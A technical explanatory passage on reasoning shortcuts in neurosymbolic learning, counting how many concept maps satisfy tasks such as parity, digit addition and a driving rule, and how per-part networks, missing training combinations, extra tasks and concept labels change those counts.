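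A per-part extractor can use separate networks or one shared network. Separate networks can apply a different function to each part, so α(g) = (a₁(g₁), …, aₙ(gₙ)). A shared network applies the same function to every part, so α(g) = (a(g₁), …, a(gₙ)). Separate networks can also all learn the same function, so sharing can lower the count but never raise it.

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues call an extractor "disentangled" if each predicted concept depends only on the matching true concept. Their definition allows a different function for each concept, but they suggest using the same network for each. These two choices can give different counts of the maps that satisfy the knowledge base.

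Reading each part of the input separately considerably reduces the number of candidate maps, whether the parts share one network or each has its own. For a pair of digits, a shared network can realise 10¹⁰ maps and separate networks 10²⁰, compared with 10²⁰⁰ for an unrestricted extractor.

The product formula for unrestricted extractors no longer applies, and according to Marconato and colleagues, the disentangled count has no compact closed form in general. But for many individual rules, a few lines of algebra give the count. The counts below assume that every combination of concepts occurs in the training data.

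### Parity

Take n bits and separate networks. A surviving map must satisfy

a₁(g₁) ⊕ … ⊕ aₙ(gₙ) = g₁ ⊕ … ⊕ gₙ for all g,

where ⊕ is XOR. Changing one true bit and leaving the others alone changes the right-hand side, so the left-hand side must change too. Only one network has received a new input, so that network must give different outputs for 0 and 1. It therefore either keeps its bit or flips it.

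Each flip reverses the predicted parity, so the label stays correct exactly when an even number of networks flip. Half of all subsets of the n networks have an even size, which leaves 2^(n−1) maps.

A shared network must flip all the bits or none of them. Flipping all n bits preserves the parity only if n is even. So two maps survive when n is even, and only the intended one survives when n is odd.

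| Bits | Separate networks: all maps | Separate networks: surviving maps | Shared network: all maps | Shared network: surviving maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 64 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

For three-bit XOR, four maps satisfy the knowledge base when a separate network reads each bit. These are the intended map and the three maps that flip two of the bits. With an unrestricted extractor, 65,536 maps satisfy it.

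The remaining shortcuts are also milder than those of an unrestricted extractor, which can discard a bit or store the label in a single concept. A flipping network still distinguishes every 0 from every 1 but swaps their names, so a user who reads the concepts by name gets the wrong answer for every image.

### Two published checks

The 2023 paper argues that two training examples are enough to settle three-bit XOR in the disentangled case:

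α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0
α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(1) = 1

XORing a bit with itself gives 0, so the first equation reduces to α(0) = 0. The second then gives α(1) = 1. The argument is correct, but it uses the same α in all three positions, so it applies only when the positions share a network.

With separate networks, the two equations become a₁(0) ⊕ a₂(0) ⊕ a₃(0) = 0 and a₁(0) ⊕ a₂(0) ⊕ a₃(1) = 1. They don't constrain how the first two networks read a 1, and 16 of the 64 maps satisfy them. Adding the other six combinations of bits leaves four maps, the intended one and three shortcuts that no further data can remove. The paper's definition of disentanglement therefore doesn't guarantee a count of one for this task, but its suggested implementation does. This is consistent with the paper's finding that none of its disentangled XOR models learned a shortcut.

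The 2026 overview has the opposite mismatch. In its two-bit XOR example, Marconato and colleagues apply one function to both bits but give the total number of maps as 2² × 2² = 16, which is the total for separate networks. A shared network can produce only four maps, because there are only four functions from one bit to one bit. The conclusion that flipping both bits is the only shortcut still holds, because two maps satisfy the knowledge base in either case. With three bits, the error would matter, because four maps satisfy the knowledge base with separate networks and only one does with a shared network.

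### Adding digits

For addition with a shared network, the ten pairs of equal digits, out of a hundred possible pairs, are enough to rule out every map except the intended one. If both images show the digit i, the label is 2i and the model predicts a(i) + a(i), so a(i) must equal i. Marconato and colleagues use this argument in their appendix.

Separate networks could in principle make errors that cancel. A surviving map must satisfy a₁(i) + a₂(j) = i + j for all i and j, which rearranges to

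a₁(i) − i = j − a₂(j).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on j and the right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so both must equal some constant s. The first network then adds s to every digit and the second subtracts s. But the first network can only output digits from 0 to 9, so s can't be positive, because the output for a 9 would be above 9, and it can't be negative, because the output for a 0 would be below 0. So s = 0, and the count is one for separate networks too.

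This result depends on the range having ends. Suppose the label is only the last digit of the sum, so that 7 + 8 gives 5. Addition then wraps around, with 9 + 1 giving 0, and nothing rules out a shift. With separate networks, all ten values of s remain possible. With a shared network, both digits shift by the same amount, so 2s must be a multiple of 10. This leaves s = 0 and s = 5, so the count is 2. Parity is the same kind of task, with addition modulo 2.

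### Red lights and pedestrians

For the driving rule, the count falls from 27 to 1 with either kind of per-part extractor. "Go" has a single concept vector, (0,0), so each network must output 0 when its object is absent. If there is only a red light, the pedestrian network outputs 0 and the label is "stop", so the red-light network must output 1. By the same reasoning, the pedestrian network must output 1 when there is a pedestrian and the light is green.

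This argument works for any rule with yes-or-no concepts in which some label has exactly one concept vector, g*. A surviving map must send g* to itself, so each network reads its own value in g* correctly. If one concept in g* changes, the label changes, because no other vector has the label of g*, and so the prediction must change too. Only the network for that concept has a new input, so its output must change, and with two possible values the new output must be correct. Every network therefore reads both values of its concept correctly.

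The three-concept version of the driving rule meets this condition too, so its count falls from 823,543 to one.

Such an extractor can be difficult to build. Two handwritten digits come as separate images, but a dashcam photo has to be cropped into a red-light part and a pedestrian part, and a pedestrian may be standing in front of the traffic light. A network that receives the whole photo does not read the parts separately, even if its only output is "red light", because it can still respond to pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues treat the concepts within each group as predicted together in their calculation for the full BDD-OIA dataset, so this reduction does not apply there.

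### A test for a shared network

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, give a simple condition that covers parity with an odd number of bits as well as addition. They call it M-unambiguity, and the 2026 overview calls it k-unambiguity, where M or k is the number of parts. A rule is k-unambiguous if repeating one concept value k times gives a different label for each value:

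β(v, …, v) ≠ β(w, …, w) whenever v ≠ w.

The sum of two digits qualifies because pairs of equal digits all give different sums: 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. The product also qualifies because the squares of the digits are all different. Two-bit XOR does not qualify because (0,0) and (1,1) both give 0.

*If a rule is k-unambiguous and every repeated vector occurs in the training data, the count for a shared network is one.*

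Suppose the function a gives a surviving map. On the input (v, …, v), the model predicts (a(v), …, a(v)), which must have the same label as (v, …, v). By k-unambiguity, two repeated vectors share a label only if they repeat the same value, so a(v) = v. This holds for every v, so a is the identity.

The proof uses only the repeated vectors, which are two out of four for a pair of bits and ten out of a hundred for a pair of digits. The other vectors can also rule out wrong maps, so a rule can fail the condition and still have a count of one.

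With a shared network, the rule "first bit and not second bit" leaves only the intended map, even though it is not k-unambiguous. It fails that condition because it gives 0 for both (0,0) and (1,1). But (1,0) is the only vector with the label 1, so the network must send it to itself, which means a(1) = 1 and a(0) = 0.

| Rule | k-unambiguous? | Surviving maps, shared network | Surviving maps, separate networks |
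|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Red light or pedestrian | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Three-bit parity | yes | 1 | 4 |
| Copy the first bit, ignore the second | yes | 1 | 4 |
| First bit and not second bit | no | 1 | 1 |
| Two-bit XOR | no | 2 | 2 |
| Last digit of the sum of two digits | no | 2 | 10 |

Under the rule that copies the first bit, no label depends on the second bit, so a separate network for the second bit could learn any of the four functions of one bit. A network shared by both bits has to read the first bit correctly, so it also reads the second correctly.

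The overview also describes a weaker test from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, which checks whether swapping two concept values can turn one valid map into another. According to Marconato and colleagues, passing this test is necessary for a task to be free of shortcuts, but not sufficient. For example, suppose the same network reads each of three digits from 0 to 2, and the label is their sum modulo 3. Swapping any two values changes some labels, so the task passes the test. But adding 1 to every value, modulo 3, changes the sum by a multiple of 3 and so preserves every label. Adding 2 also preserves every label, so the count is 3, including the intended map.

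### From the count to a learnability theorem

Wang and colleagues study a learner's errors rather than count maps. They prove that, for a shared network and a known rule, k-unambiguity is necessary and sufficient for a learner that sees only labels to make few mistakes on the individual parts, given enough training examples.

The rule "first bit and not second bit" has a count of one even though it isn't k-unambiguous. This is consistent with k-unambiguity being necessary for learnability, because the count depends on the particular training data. Learnability requires a training-set size that works for every possible distribution of parts, including one that always produces the same image. If every image shows a 0, every label is 0, and a network that reads each 0 as a 1 still gets every label right.

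The problem remains when both values occur but one is very rare. Suppose one image in a million shows a 1, and the network flips every bit. It misreads every image, but it gets the label wrong only when exactly one of the two images shows a 1, which happens in about two of every million pairs. A training set of 100,000 pairs would probably contain no such pair. Because the count ignores frequencies, it is still one for this task.

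The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The parts of each training example are independent draws from the same distribution, and the rule gives the label without noise.
- Some network in the family gets every label right.
- The family has a finite Natarajan dimension, a measure of how many different ways its classifiers can label a set of inputs.
- The learner finds a network that makes no label errors on the training set.

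The first assumption makes the repeated vectors appear. If a digit makes up a tenth of the images, independent draws give a pair of that digit in one example out of a hundred. The distribution can be anything and need not include every concept value. A value that never occurs doesn't count towards the error, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

The proof is a version of the counting argument that tolerates errors. Suppose a random part has true value v and the network misreads it as w with probability E(v,w). All k parts then show v and are misread as w with probability E(v,w)^k, by independence. Under k-unambiguity, each such event produces a wrong label, so the label error is at least the sum of these powers. An inequality between averages turns this into a limit on the total error per part:

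error per part ≤ (c(c−1))^((k−1)/k) × (label error)^(1/k),

where c is the number of concept values. For two digits, this is the square root of 90 times the label error. A model that gets one sum in 10,000 wrong could, according to this bound, misread up to 9.5% of digits. At a label error of 1%, the bound is 95% and says almost nothing.

The bound is far too pessimistic for addition because it uses only examples in which the same mistake affects both digits. A sum is also wrong whenever exactly one digit is misread. Wang and colleagues combine this fact with a second condition, 1-unambiguity, which requires at least one position where changing the value always changes the label. Sums satisfy this condition, but products don't, because changing 0 × 1 to 0 × 2 leaves the product at 0.

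Let r be the share of digits that the network misreads. The network misreads exactly one of the two digits with probability 2r(1−r), which can't exceed the label error. If the label error is one in 10,000, r must be below about 0.005% or above about 99.995%. The earlier bound of 9.5% rules out the second range, so the network reads nearly every digit correctly.

Two-bit XOR shows why both 1-unambiguity and k-unambiguity are needed. It is 1-unambiguous because changing one bit always changes the label, so a network with few label errors must be almost always right or almost always wrong about the bits. But XOR is not k-unambiguous, so the network can still be almost always wrong, as it is when it learns the map that flips both bits.

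The second condition also greatly reduces the number of examples the theorem requires. With k-unambiguity alone, the main factor is c^(2k−2)/ε^k, where ε is the target error per part. For an error of 1%, this is a million for two digits and ten billion for three. With both conditions, the factor is 1/ε, or 100, for any number of digits. Both factors leave out constants, logarithms and the capacity of the network. The theorem gives a number of examples that suffices in the worst case, so it doesn't predict how many a real training run needs.

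The last assumption is hard to meet because directly minimising the number of label errors is intractable even for linear classifiers. Wang and colleagues therefore also prove an error bound, under both conditions, for a version of the semantic loss that considers only the most probable concept vectors for each label.

### Separate networks in the theorem

When there are several networks, Wang and colleagues replace k-unambiguity with multi-unambiguity. A network may read several parts of the input, and the condition covers only inputs where all the parts read by the same network have the same value. Changing that value for one network, with the others fixed, must always change the label.

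One of their examples combines sharing with separation. One network reads two digits from 1 to 9, another reads an operator (+ or ×), and the label is the result. The condition fails because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so if every digit in the data were a 2, the labels couldn't distinguish the operators. The condition holds if the digits run from 3 to 9.

When the data contains every combination, the count is one even for the digits 1 to 9. A result of 1 can only come from 1 × 1, so the networks must read 1 and × correctly. The examples i × 1 then determine how the networks read every other digit, and 1 + 1 = 2 determines how they read the plus sign. As with k-unambiguity, the condition is stricter than necessary when the data has full support.

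Multi-unambiguity is not enough for Wang and colleagues' theorem. Addition with a separate network for each digit satisfies it, but if the first image is always a 1 and the second is always a 7, the networks can output 7 and 1 instead. The sum is still 8, so the mistake can't be detected from the labels. Wang and colleagues therefore also assume that every network in the family has an error rate below some fixed limit R, itself below 100%. They describe this assumption as mild, because each network only has to be slightly better than always wrong.

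For parity, I think ruling out the shortcuts depends mostly on the assumption. Every shortcut with separate networks flips at least two bits, and a network that flips its bit is wrong about every image. The assumption therefore removes all 2^(n−1) − 1 shortcuts, while the labels alone can't remove any. But it can't hold for an ordinary classifier trained from scratch, because swapping the two outputs of a network that reads a bit correctly gives a network that flips it, and the family normally contains both. Something other than the labels has to exclude the flipped version, and Wang and colleagues suggest a small set of directly labelled images.

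## How does the count change when the training data omit combinations?

In MNIST-EvenOdd, a standard test for reasoning shortcuts, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits, but the training data include only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Each omitted pair removes one condition from the sum in Theorem 2. This raises or lowers the count depending on whether a concept map needs an output for vectors that never occur, which makes no difference with full data.

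### Two ways to count

Suppose the training data for two-bit XOR never contain (1,1), and the extractor is unrestricted. Each of the other three vectors has two destinations with the correct label, so the count is 2³ = 8 if a map only needs outputs for the training support. If the map also needs an output for (1,1), that output can be any of the four vectors, because (1,1) has no training label, and the count is 8 × 4 = 32. When the training data contain all four vectors, both counts are 16.

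The all-vectors count includes the choices for vectors outside the support, and the seen-vectors count leaves them out. For an unrestricted extractor, suppose that s_y of the n_y vectors with label y occur in the data and that m vectors are missing in total. Then

seen-vectors count = Π over labels y of n_y^(s_y),

all-vectors count = |C|^m × Π over labels y of n_y^(s_y).

Removing a vector with label y therefore divides the seen-vectors count by n_y and multiplies the all-vectors count by |C|/n_y.

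Marconato and colleagues (2023) claim that incomplete support loosens the condition on the maps, so more of them satisfy it. This is true of the all-vectors count, which can't fall because a map that passes every check still passes when one is removed. But the seen-vectors count for an unrestricted extractor can't rise, so it doesn't support the claim.

The paper is not consistent about which count it uses. Its proof matches maps to extractors only on the training support, since two extractors that differ only on images that never occur have the same likelihood. Its appendix also counts two solutions for a small addition task with the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, and both cover only the digits 0 to 3. If the shared network also needs an output for each of the other six digits, there are two million solutions.

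The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues defines shortcuts to include maps that are wrong only outside the support, so its definition fits the all-vectors count. He and Li's enumeration fits the seen-vectors count.

The all-vectors count is the relevant one if new combinations will appear after training, and the seen-vectors count is enough if they won't. But the seen-vectors count is a poor measure of how informative a dataset is. If a driving dataset contains only empty roads with green lights, its seen-vectors count is 1, because "go" has only one concept vector. Its all-vectors count is 4³ = 64, because the data contain no information about red lights or pedestrians.

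### What the extra maps get wrong

The 32 maps for XOR without (1,1) are the 16 that survive with full data and 16 new ones. Each new map sends (1,1) to a vector with the wrong label, since otherwise it would have survived with full data too. In any task, every map that enters the all-vectors count because of missing data gives a wrong label on some omitted combination.

These maps are easier to detect than the shortcuts that remain with full data, because a labelled test set containing the omitted combinations is enough to detect them without concept annotations. They are also more dangerous for the original task. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops for them, but a car trained on incomplete data may not stop.

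The size of the increase depends on which combination is missing. For the driving rule, removing any of the three "stop" vectors multiplies the all-vectors count by 4/3, from 27 to 36. Removing the empty road, the only vector in its label class, multiplies the count by 4, to 108.

### When red lights always come with pedestrians

For per-part extractors, the two counts often agree. A per-part map consists of one function for each network, and these functions also determine its output on unseen combinations. If every possible concept value for each network occurs somewhere in the training data, the data cover every part of the map and the two counts are equal. Otherwise, each missing value multiplies the all-vectors count by the number of outputs available for it.

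Suppose one network detects red lights and another detects pedestrians, and every training photo with a red light also shows a pedestrian. This could easily happen if the photos come from busy crossings, where people walk when the cars stop. The training data then omit the combination (1,0), a red light without a pedestrian.

As with full data, the pedestrian network must be correct, and the red-light network must output 0 when there is no red light. When both objects are present, the pedestrian network already ensures that the label is "stop", so the red-light network can output either 0 or 1. This leaves two maps, the intended one and one that ignores red lights. A car using the second map would drive through a red light whenever nobody was crossing.

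The cost of losing other combinations varies:

| Missing combination (red light, pedestrian) | Separate networks | Unrestricted, all vectors | Unrestricted, seen vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 36 | 9 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 36 | 9 |
| (0,1) | 2 | 36 | 9 |
| (0,0) | 8 | 108 | 27 |

With separate networks, omitting photos that show both a red light and a pedestrian doesn't change the count, because the other three combinations already determine both networks. If photos of an empty road are omitted instead, every label is "stop" and eight maps satisfy the knowledge base, including one that predicts a red light in every photo.

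More generally, the earlier proof covers any rule with n yes-or-no concepts in which some label has exactly one concept vector. It uses only that vector and the n vectors that differ from it in one concept, so these n + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations are enough to leave only the intended map. For the three-concept driving rule, four of the eight combinations are enough.

For two-bit XOR with separate networks, omitting any one of the four combinations also leaves the same two maps as the full data, because the missing condition follows from the other three.

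### Errors that must cancel

For addition with a shared network, a drawing can replace most of the algebra. Each of the ten digits is a point, and a line joins two points if that pair occurs in the training data. A pair of equal digits, such as 4 + 4, is a loop from a point to itself. The order of the digits doesn't matter, because the same network processes both.

Let a(i) be the network's output for digit i, and let e(i) = a(i) − i be its error. If the pair i and j occurs in the data, the predicted sum must be correct:

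a(i) + a(j) = i + j, so e(i) = −e(j).

The errors at the two ends of each line must therefore cancel. If the network reads a 4 as a 6, it must read every digit joined to 4 as two less than its true value, every digit joined to one of those as two more, and so on through the connected group.

A loop makes a digit's error equal to its own negative, so the error must be 0. An odd cycle, such as the triangle formed by 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3, has the same effect because the error changes sign an odd number of times around the cycle. In either case, the lines force every other error in the group to be 0 too, so the network reads all the group's digits correctly.

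A group without a loop or an odd cycle splits into two sides, with every line running from one side to the other. The network can add a shift t to every digit on one side, U, and subtract t from every digit on the other, D. This preserves all the training sums, and the only remaining restriction is that outputs must lie between 0 and 9:

- The largest positive shift is the smaller of 9 − max(U) and min(D).
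- The largest negative shift, in absolute value, is the smaller of min(U) and 9 − max(D).

The number of maps for the group is the sum of these two limits plus 1, for the shift of zero. A digit that never occurs forms a group of its own with ten possible outputs. No lines connect different groups, so the total number of maps is the product of the numbers for each group.

### A task with two training examples

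The 2026 overview uses a toy version of digit addition to introduce shortcuts. The example has only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and an extractor that reads the images separately. The drawing has two lines, which join 4 to 5 and 3 to 2.

In the first group, the network can shift 4 up by at most 5 or down by at most 4, while 5 moves the other way. That gives 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 maps. In the second group, it can shift 3 up by at most 2, because 2 can't go below 0, or down by at most 3. That gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 maps. Together, the groups have 10 × 6 = 60 maps on the four digits seen, including the intended one. The six unseen digits multiply this by 10⁶, for an all-vectors count of 60 million.

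Reading the digits separately gives no advantage on the seen digits in this task. An unrestricted extractor also has a seen-vectors count of 60, because ten digit pairs sum to 9 and six sum to 5. A per-part extractor has fewer maps only when the same digit occurs in different pairs and the network has to read it consistently, but no digit occurs twice here.

Adding the example 4 + 3 = 7 to the training data joins the two groups into a chain, 5–4–3–2, which leaves a single shift with six possible values. Also adding 3 + 5 = 8 completes a triangle of 3, 4 and 5, so the network must read all four digits correctly.

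*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes a dataset called MN-H that has one group with a loop and one without. It uses only the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. According to the paper, the sums determine 0 and 1 but leave several consistent assignments for 2, 3 and 4. The drawing explains why: 0 has a loop and passes its zero error on to 1, while the lines from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4 form neither a loop nor an odd cycle. If the network can output only the digits 0 to 4, three maps remain:

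| Shift of 2 | Output for 2 | Output for 3 | Output for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If it can output any digit up to 9, the count rises to six. So allowing more outputs can change the count even when the extra values never occur in the data.

### Nine pairs are enough for ten digits

The earlier proof for addition with a shared network used the ten pairs of equal digits. A set of nine pairs with no loop or odd cycle can be enough to prove the same result.

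If the training data contain only the sums 1 + 0, 1 + 2, 1 + 3 and so on up to 1 + 9, a network that gets every sum right must classify all ten digits correctly. If it maps 1 to 1 + t, it must map every other digit j to j − t. It then maps 0 to −t, so t can't be positive, and it maps 9 to 9 − t, so t can't be negative. Therefore t must be zero.

Ten digits need at least nine pairs. A connected group with a loop or an odd cycle has at least as many lines as digits. In any other connected group, the number of lines is at least the number of digits minus one, and only the range from 0 to 9 can rule out shifts. This requires 0 and 9 to be on the same side, where 0 blocks the downward shift and 9 blocks the upward one. Only one group can contain both 0 and 9, so if all shifts are ruled out, at most one group has fewer lines than digits, and it has only one fewer.

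Separate networks need at least 18 pairs. The drawing then has twenty points, one for each digit in each network, because the two networks can make different errors on the same digit. Every line joins a point of one network to a point of the other, so loops and odd cycles are impossible and only the range can rule out shifts. The range can do this for at most two groups, so the twenty points need at least 20 − 2 = 18 lines. One set that works is 0 + 0, 0 + 1, …, 0 + 8 and 1 + 9, 2 + 9, …, 9 + 9.

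### MNIST-EvenOdd

The training set of MNIST-EvenOdd has 6,720 examples but only eight different sums of digits, each in both orders:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The even digits form the chain 0–6–4–8–2 and the odd digits form the chain 5–1–9–3–7. Neither contains a loop or an odd cycle, so each chain has one free shift.

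Every sum pairs a low digit (0 to 4) with a high digit (5 to 9). A shortcut can therefore raise the low digits of a chain and lower its high digits by the same amount. For the even chain, the shift can't be negative, because 0 would fall below 0, and it can't exceed 5, because 4 would rise above 9. This leaves six maps:

| Shift | Output for 0 | Output for 2 | Output for 4 | Output for 6 | Output for 8 |
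|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The odd chain also has six, because raising 1 and 3 and lowering 5, 7 and 9 by the same amount works for every shift from 0 to 5. A negative shift would push 9 above the range, and a shift of 6 would push 5 below it.

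*A shared network has 6 × 6 = 36 maps that satisfy MNIST-EvenOdd, of which 35 are shortcuts.*

All ten digits occur in the data, so the all-vectors and seen-vectors counts are both 36. With separate networks, each chain splits into two independent copies, because each network reads only one of the two digits in an example. The count is then 6⁴ = 1,296.

For an unrestricted extractor, the two ways of counting give very different results. The seen-vectors count is 63⁸, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, and the 84 missing pairs raise the all-vectors count to about 2.5 × 10¹⁸². The count with all 100 pairs is between them, at about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

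### The published count of 49

The 2023 appendix gives 7 × 7 = 49 instead of 36 for a per-part extractor. Marconato and colleagues start from the ten possible outputs for the digit 8 and exclude 0, 1 and 3 as inconsistent with the other sums, which leaves seven. They also count seven for the odd digits, by symmetry.

They are right to exclude 0 and 1 as readings of 8, but they should have excluded 2 and 9 instead of 3. Reading 8 as 3 is the last row of the table above, where all four even sums are correct: 5 + 1 = 6, 7 + 3 = 10, 9 + 1 = 10 and 9 + 3 = 12. If the network reads 8 as 2, it has to read 4 as 10 to make 4 + 8 = 12. If it reads 8 as 9, it has to read 4 as 3 and 6 as 7, and then 0 as −1. The valid outputs for 8 are the six digits from 3 to 8.

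*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already listed the solution that the appendix excludes, in which 0 becomes 5, 2 becomes 7, 6 becomes 1 and 8 becomes 3, as a shortcut that training often finds. That paper introduced the method of treating the sums as a system of linear equations. It also points out that the four even sums contain five unknowns and so have infinitely many real solutions. Only six of these consist entirely of digits.

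The 2024 BEARS paper by Marconato and colleagues also gives the figure 49, but as the number of shortcuts. The original 49 included the intended map, so there would have been 48 shortcuts even without the arithmetic error. The corrected count is 36 maps, of which 35 are shortcuts. The task is still ambiguous, but a counting program tested on it should return 36.

### Which missing pair would help most?

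The eight sums of MNIST-EvenOdd form two chains of five digits, so a ninth sum could join them into the kind of nine-pair set that leaves only the intended map. Whether it does depends on which two digits it contains:

| Digits in the extra sum | Example | Maps left for a shared network |
|---|---|---|
| One low and one high, both even or both odd | 0 + 8 = 8 | 36 |
| One low and one high, one even and one odd | 0 + 9 = 9 | 6 |
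| Both low or both high, both even or both odd | 0 + 2 = 2 | 6 |
| Both low or both high, one even and one odd | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The sum 0 + 8 rules out no concept maps because the errors of 0 and 8 already cancel. The sum 0 + 2 forces the shift of the even chain to be zero but leaves the odd chain free. The sum 0 + 9 makes the two chains shift by the same amount.

Including 0 + 1 in the training data removes all 35 shortcuts. Both digits are low, so every shortcut raises at least one of them and lowers neither, which makes the predicted sum greater than 1.

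*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* reports that its swap test can miss a shortcut even when the constraint graph is connected, and this happens in the task with 0 + 9 added. Besides the intended map, one map that gives every digit a different output survives. It adds five to each digit from 0 to 4 and subtracts five from each digit from 5 to 9. Swapping two outputs can't turn one map into the other, so the test finds no problem.

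The same paper presents a greedy algorithm that repairs ambiguous tasks by adding constraints until only the intended map remains. It takes at most as many rounds as there are alternative maps. Finding the smallest set of additions is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every task. For MNIST-EvenOdd, the drawing shows that one extra sum is enough, and that 12 of the 25 sums that combine an even digit with an odd one would work.

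## How do extra tasks, concept labels and reconstruction change the count?

Shortcuts can remain even after the training data includes every combination of concepts. With an unrestricted extractor, three-bit XOR still has 65,535 shortcuts when all eight concept vectors occur in training, so removing them requires another kind of information. Marconato and colleagues analyse labels for further tasks, labels on the concepts, and a penalty for failing to reconstruct the input in Propositions 4 to 6 of the 2023 paper.

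Extra tasks, concept labels and reconstruction each add a term to the training loss. The intended map gives every term its best possible value at once, so a map is optimal overall only if it is optimal for each term. Each added term therefore puts one more condition inside the braces in the formula, joined to the existing one by "and". This can lower the count, but it can't raise it or bring it below one.

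The counts have closed forms when the extractor is unrestricted and the support is full. Here v_y is the number of concept vectors with concept labels in the class of label y.

| Addition to the label likelihood | Extra condition on α | Surviving maps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | Π n_y^(n_y) |
| Further tasks | β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every further task t | Π m^m, where m is the number of vectors with a given combination of labels |
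| Concept labels | α(g) = g for every labelled vector g | Π n_y^(n_y − v_y) |
| Reconstruction | α(g) ≠ α(g′) whenever g ≠ g′ | Π n_y! |
| Concept labels and reconstruction | both of the above | Π (n_y − v_y)! |

Some popular additions don't fit this scheme because the intended map doesn't score best on them. Entropy regularisation, for example, rewards an extractor for using all the values of a concept equally often. If a tenth of the driving photos show a pedestrian, the intended map reports a pedestrian in a tenth of them and scores worse on this term than a map that reports pedestrians too often. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that this method takes few resources but isn't guaranteed to lower the count.

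### A second task

Proposition 4 covers a single extractor shared by several tasks, each with its own rules. The tasks may have separate datasets, as long as the true concept vectors follow the same distribution in all of them. A map is then optimal exactly when it preserves the labels of every task, as if there were one task whose label combined all the others.

Adding the task of predicting AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, to two-bit XOR reduces the count from 16 maps to 4. AND alone leaves 27. With both tasks, (0,0) and (1,1) each have a unique pair of labels, while (0,1) and (1,0) share one, so the count is 1 × 2² × 1 = 4. The sum of two bits gives the same count because XOR and AND are its two binary digits.

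A second task helps an unrestricted extractor only if it splits a label class. Predicting whether the two bits are equal would add nothing to XOR, since the answer is always the opposite of the XOR label.

For three-bit XOR, a natural second task is the majority vote. Parity and majority together determine how many of the bits are 1, which gives classes of size 1, 3, 3 and 1. The count falls from 65,536 to 3³ × 3³ = 729. Adding a single yes-or-no task to XOR can't reduce the count to one, because the eight concept vectors need eight different combinations of labels, and two yes-or-no labels give only four. In general, n independent yes-or-no concepts need at least n yes-or-no labels to reduce the count to one.

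Predicting both the sum and the product of two digits leaves much less room. If the sum is s and the product is p, the digits are the two solutions of t² − st + p = 0, so the labels determine the digits but not their order. The ten pairs of equal digits are each alone in their class, and the other 90 vectors form 45 classes of two, such as (3,5) and (5,3). The count is

N = (2²)⁴⁵ = 2⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷.

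The sum alone leaves about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps and the product alone about 2.0 × 10⁵⁵. Adding more tasks that ignore the order of the digits, as these two do, would not lower the joint count further. Replacing the product with the signed difference, which depends on the order, would leave only the intended map, because the sum and the signed difference together determine both digits. For example, a sum of 8 and a difference of −2 can only come from 3 and 5, in that order.

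Marconato and colleagues test sums and products together on their small dataset with the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3, using one shared network. The sums allow one shortcut on these four digits, which reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. It fails on the products because it turns 1 × 3 into 0 × 4. The products allow other shortcuts, in which the network can swap 1 and 3, and can read 2 as any digit because 2 is only multiplied by 0. None of these shortcuts preserves the sums, so the two tasks together leave only the intended map on the digits that occur.

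(The paper gives 8 maps for the products, which allows only outputs from 0 to 3, although the shortcut for the sums needs a 4. If the network can output any digit, the products leave 20 maps.)

### Labels on the concepts

Proposition 5 adds a loss that compares predicted concepts with annotations. The annotations may cover only some of the concept vectors, and only some of the concepts within each vector. The closed form covers the case where every labelled vector has all its concepts labelled. Such a vector has one acceptable destination instead of n_y, so each one divides the count by n_y.

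In three-bit XOR, each parity class contains four of the eight vectors, so labelling v vectors leaves 4^(8−v) maps. Narrowing these to one map requires labelling all eight vectors, because an unlabelled vector can map to any of the four with its parity. Doing the same for digit addition requires labelling 98 of the 100 digit pairs, because only (0,0) and (9,9) have unique sums.

In their earlier workshop paper, Marconato and colleagues conclude that the supervision required grows linearly with the number of concept combinations, a number that doubles with every extra yes-or-no concept.

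By the formula, a label in a large class divides the count by more, so if there is money for only a few labels, it is better spent on large classes. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* also includes active learning, in which an algorithm chooses what people should annotate, among its remedies.

Labelling one concept on every vector can be more efficient than labelling every concept on a few vectors. Annotating the first bit on all eight vectors works like adding a second task whose label is that bit. Each combination of parity and first bit is then shared by two vectors, so the count is (2²)⁴ = 256. Annotating the second bit as well reduces the count to one, because the parity determines the third bit. This takes 16 single-bit annotations, instead of 24 for all three bits.

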